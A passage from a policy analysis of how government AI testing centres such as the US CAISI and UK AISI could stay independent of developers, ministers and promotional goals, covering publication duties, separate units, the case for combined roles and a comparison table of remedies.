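A sensible duty to publish might give the centre 60 days after a model's release to state what it tested, how long it had, what access it got and roughly what it found, with the details of any working attack kept in a classified annex. The centre could also keep a public register of the tests it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If the register listed twelve tests of American models and the centre's website had reports on seven, outsiders would at least know to ask about the other five.

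Developers might respond by sharing less, particularly if they feared that a report would appear in the week of a launch. Some would seek exemptions until the duty to report had little effect. There is support in both parties, however. The Republican senator Ted Budd and the Democrat Ro Khanna both objected when the White House halted CAISI's reports in June, but the officials who ordered the halt would presumably oppose a binding rule. The law would have to state clearly that the reports must be public, because the Pentagon's weapons testers have a duty to report each year and their department still took the reports off the internet.

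### Separate units in one body

A government can keep testing and promotion in one organisation but assign them to different staff. The EU AI Office already has separate units for safety and innovation. The inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 requires a similar separation within bodies that aren't fully independent.

Separating the testing unit from the promotional unit does little by itself to protect the tester's independence. The tester also needs a manager who isn't judged on AI adoption, a budget that the promotional unit can't take money from, and the right to publish without that unit's approval. If one director supervises both units and has to show growth soon, the testers will come under the same pressure.

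The American centre may be too small for this separation. If only a dozen people can run a difficult cyber test, moving six of them to a unit that advises federal buyers would weaken the testing that the separation is meant to protect. UK AISI is larger and has no promotional unit of its own, so in Britain the separation has to be made higher up, in the Cabinet Office. In either country, a strict separation would also block some of the exchange of knowledge that Carrigan describes.

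### The case for keeping the roles together

Some people would keep the two roles combined. Brookings argued in 2025 that testing is itself a way to promote AI, because untested products scare customers away. Its best example is facial recognition. NIST has tested developers' algorithms since 2017 and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Companies submit their products voluntarily and buyers use the rankings to choose between them, so NIST has helped the market grow by publishing how the products compare, including which ones are worse.

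The example is encouraging, but a ranking is a somewhat easier case. One company's bad result is another's good result, so the industry as a whole has no reason to want the tests softened. A finding that every leading model can help someone build a weapon would benefit none of the companies, so they could all have a reason to want that test softened.

Combining the two roles also brings political support. A bill that mentioned American leadership passed its committee with no votes against, and a bill for a body devoted only to safety might not have. British ministers justified new funding for UK AISI partly by the economic benefits of secure AI, though later ministers may expect evidence of those benefits.

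Supporters of the dual mandate also argue that developers share more with officials they regard as partners, that those officials learn how the products work, and that companies then fix the problems they find. But UK AISI has had this access, expertise and influence without any duty to promote AI. Developers seem to value skilled testers with government knowledge, which a centre can offer without also having to increase adoption. UK AISI does depend on a government that can speak for it in trade talks, as Kanishka Narayan did in October, but another part of government can do that.

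### Remedies and the dependences they address

Each remedy below is judged on its own, but several would work better together, such as a fixed term and a duty to publish.

| Remedy | Dependence on developers | Dependence on ministers | Host's economic aims | Main cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Might increase, through the consent rule | Prevents closure, not dismissal | Narrows them slightly | Duties may become outdated | Approved in committee, 29–0 |
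| $100 million a year | Reduces | Little effect | Little effect | Public money | Amendment withdrawn |
| Move to another department | Little effect | Little effect | Replaces them with the new host's aims | Disruption | Under discussion |
| Compulsory fees | Reduces | Reduces | Little effect | Cost to developers | In the June draft |
| Licensed private verifiers | Gives a right of access, but developers hire the verifier | Reduces | Little effect while Commerce issues licences | Two audits a year | FRONTIER Act under revision |
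| Federal research centres as assessors | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces | Delay | Proposed by the Federation of American Scientists |
| British power to compel access | Reduces | Little effect | Little effect | Later launches, less goodwill | No law |
| Arm's-length status for UK AISI | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces | Less influence in government | Promised in 2024 |
| Fixed term with limits on dismissal | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces | Harder to remove a poor director | In neither US text |
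| Duty to publish, with a register of tests | Reduces, if developers keep sharing models | Reduces | Reduces | Some loss of access | Optional in the US bill |
| Separate units in one body | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces | Less exchange of knowledge | In use at the EU AI Office |
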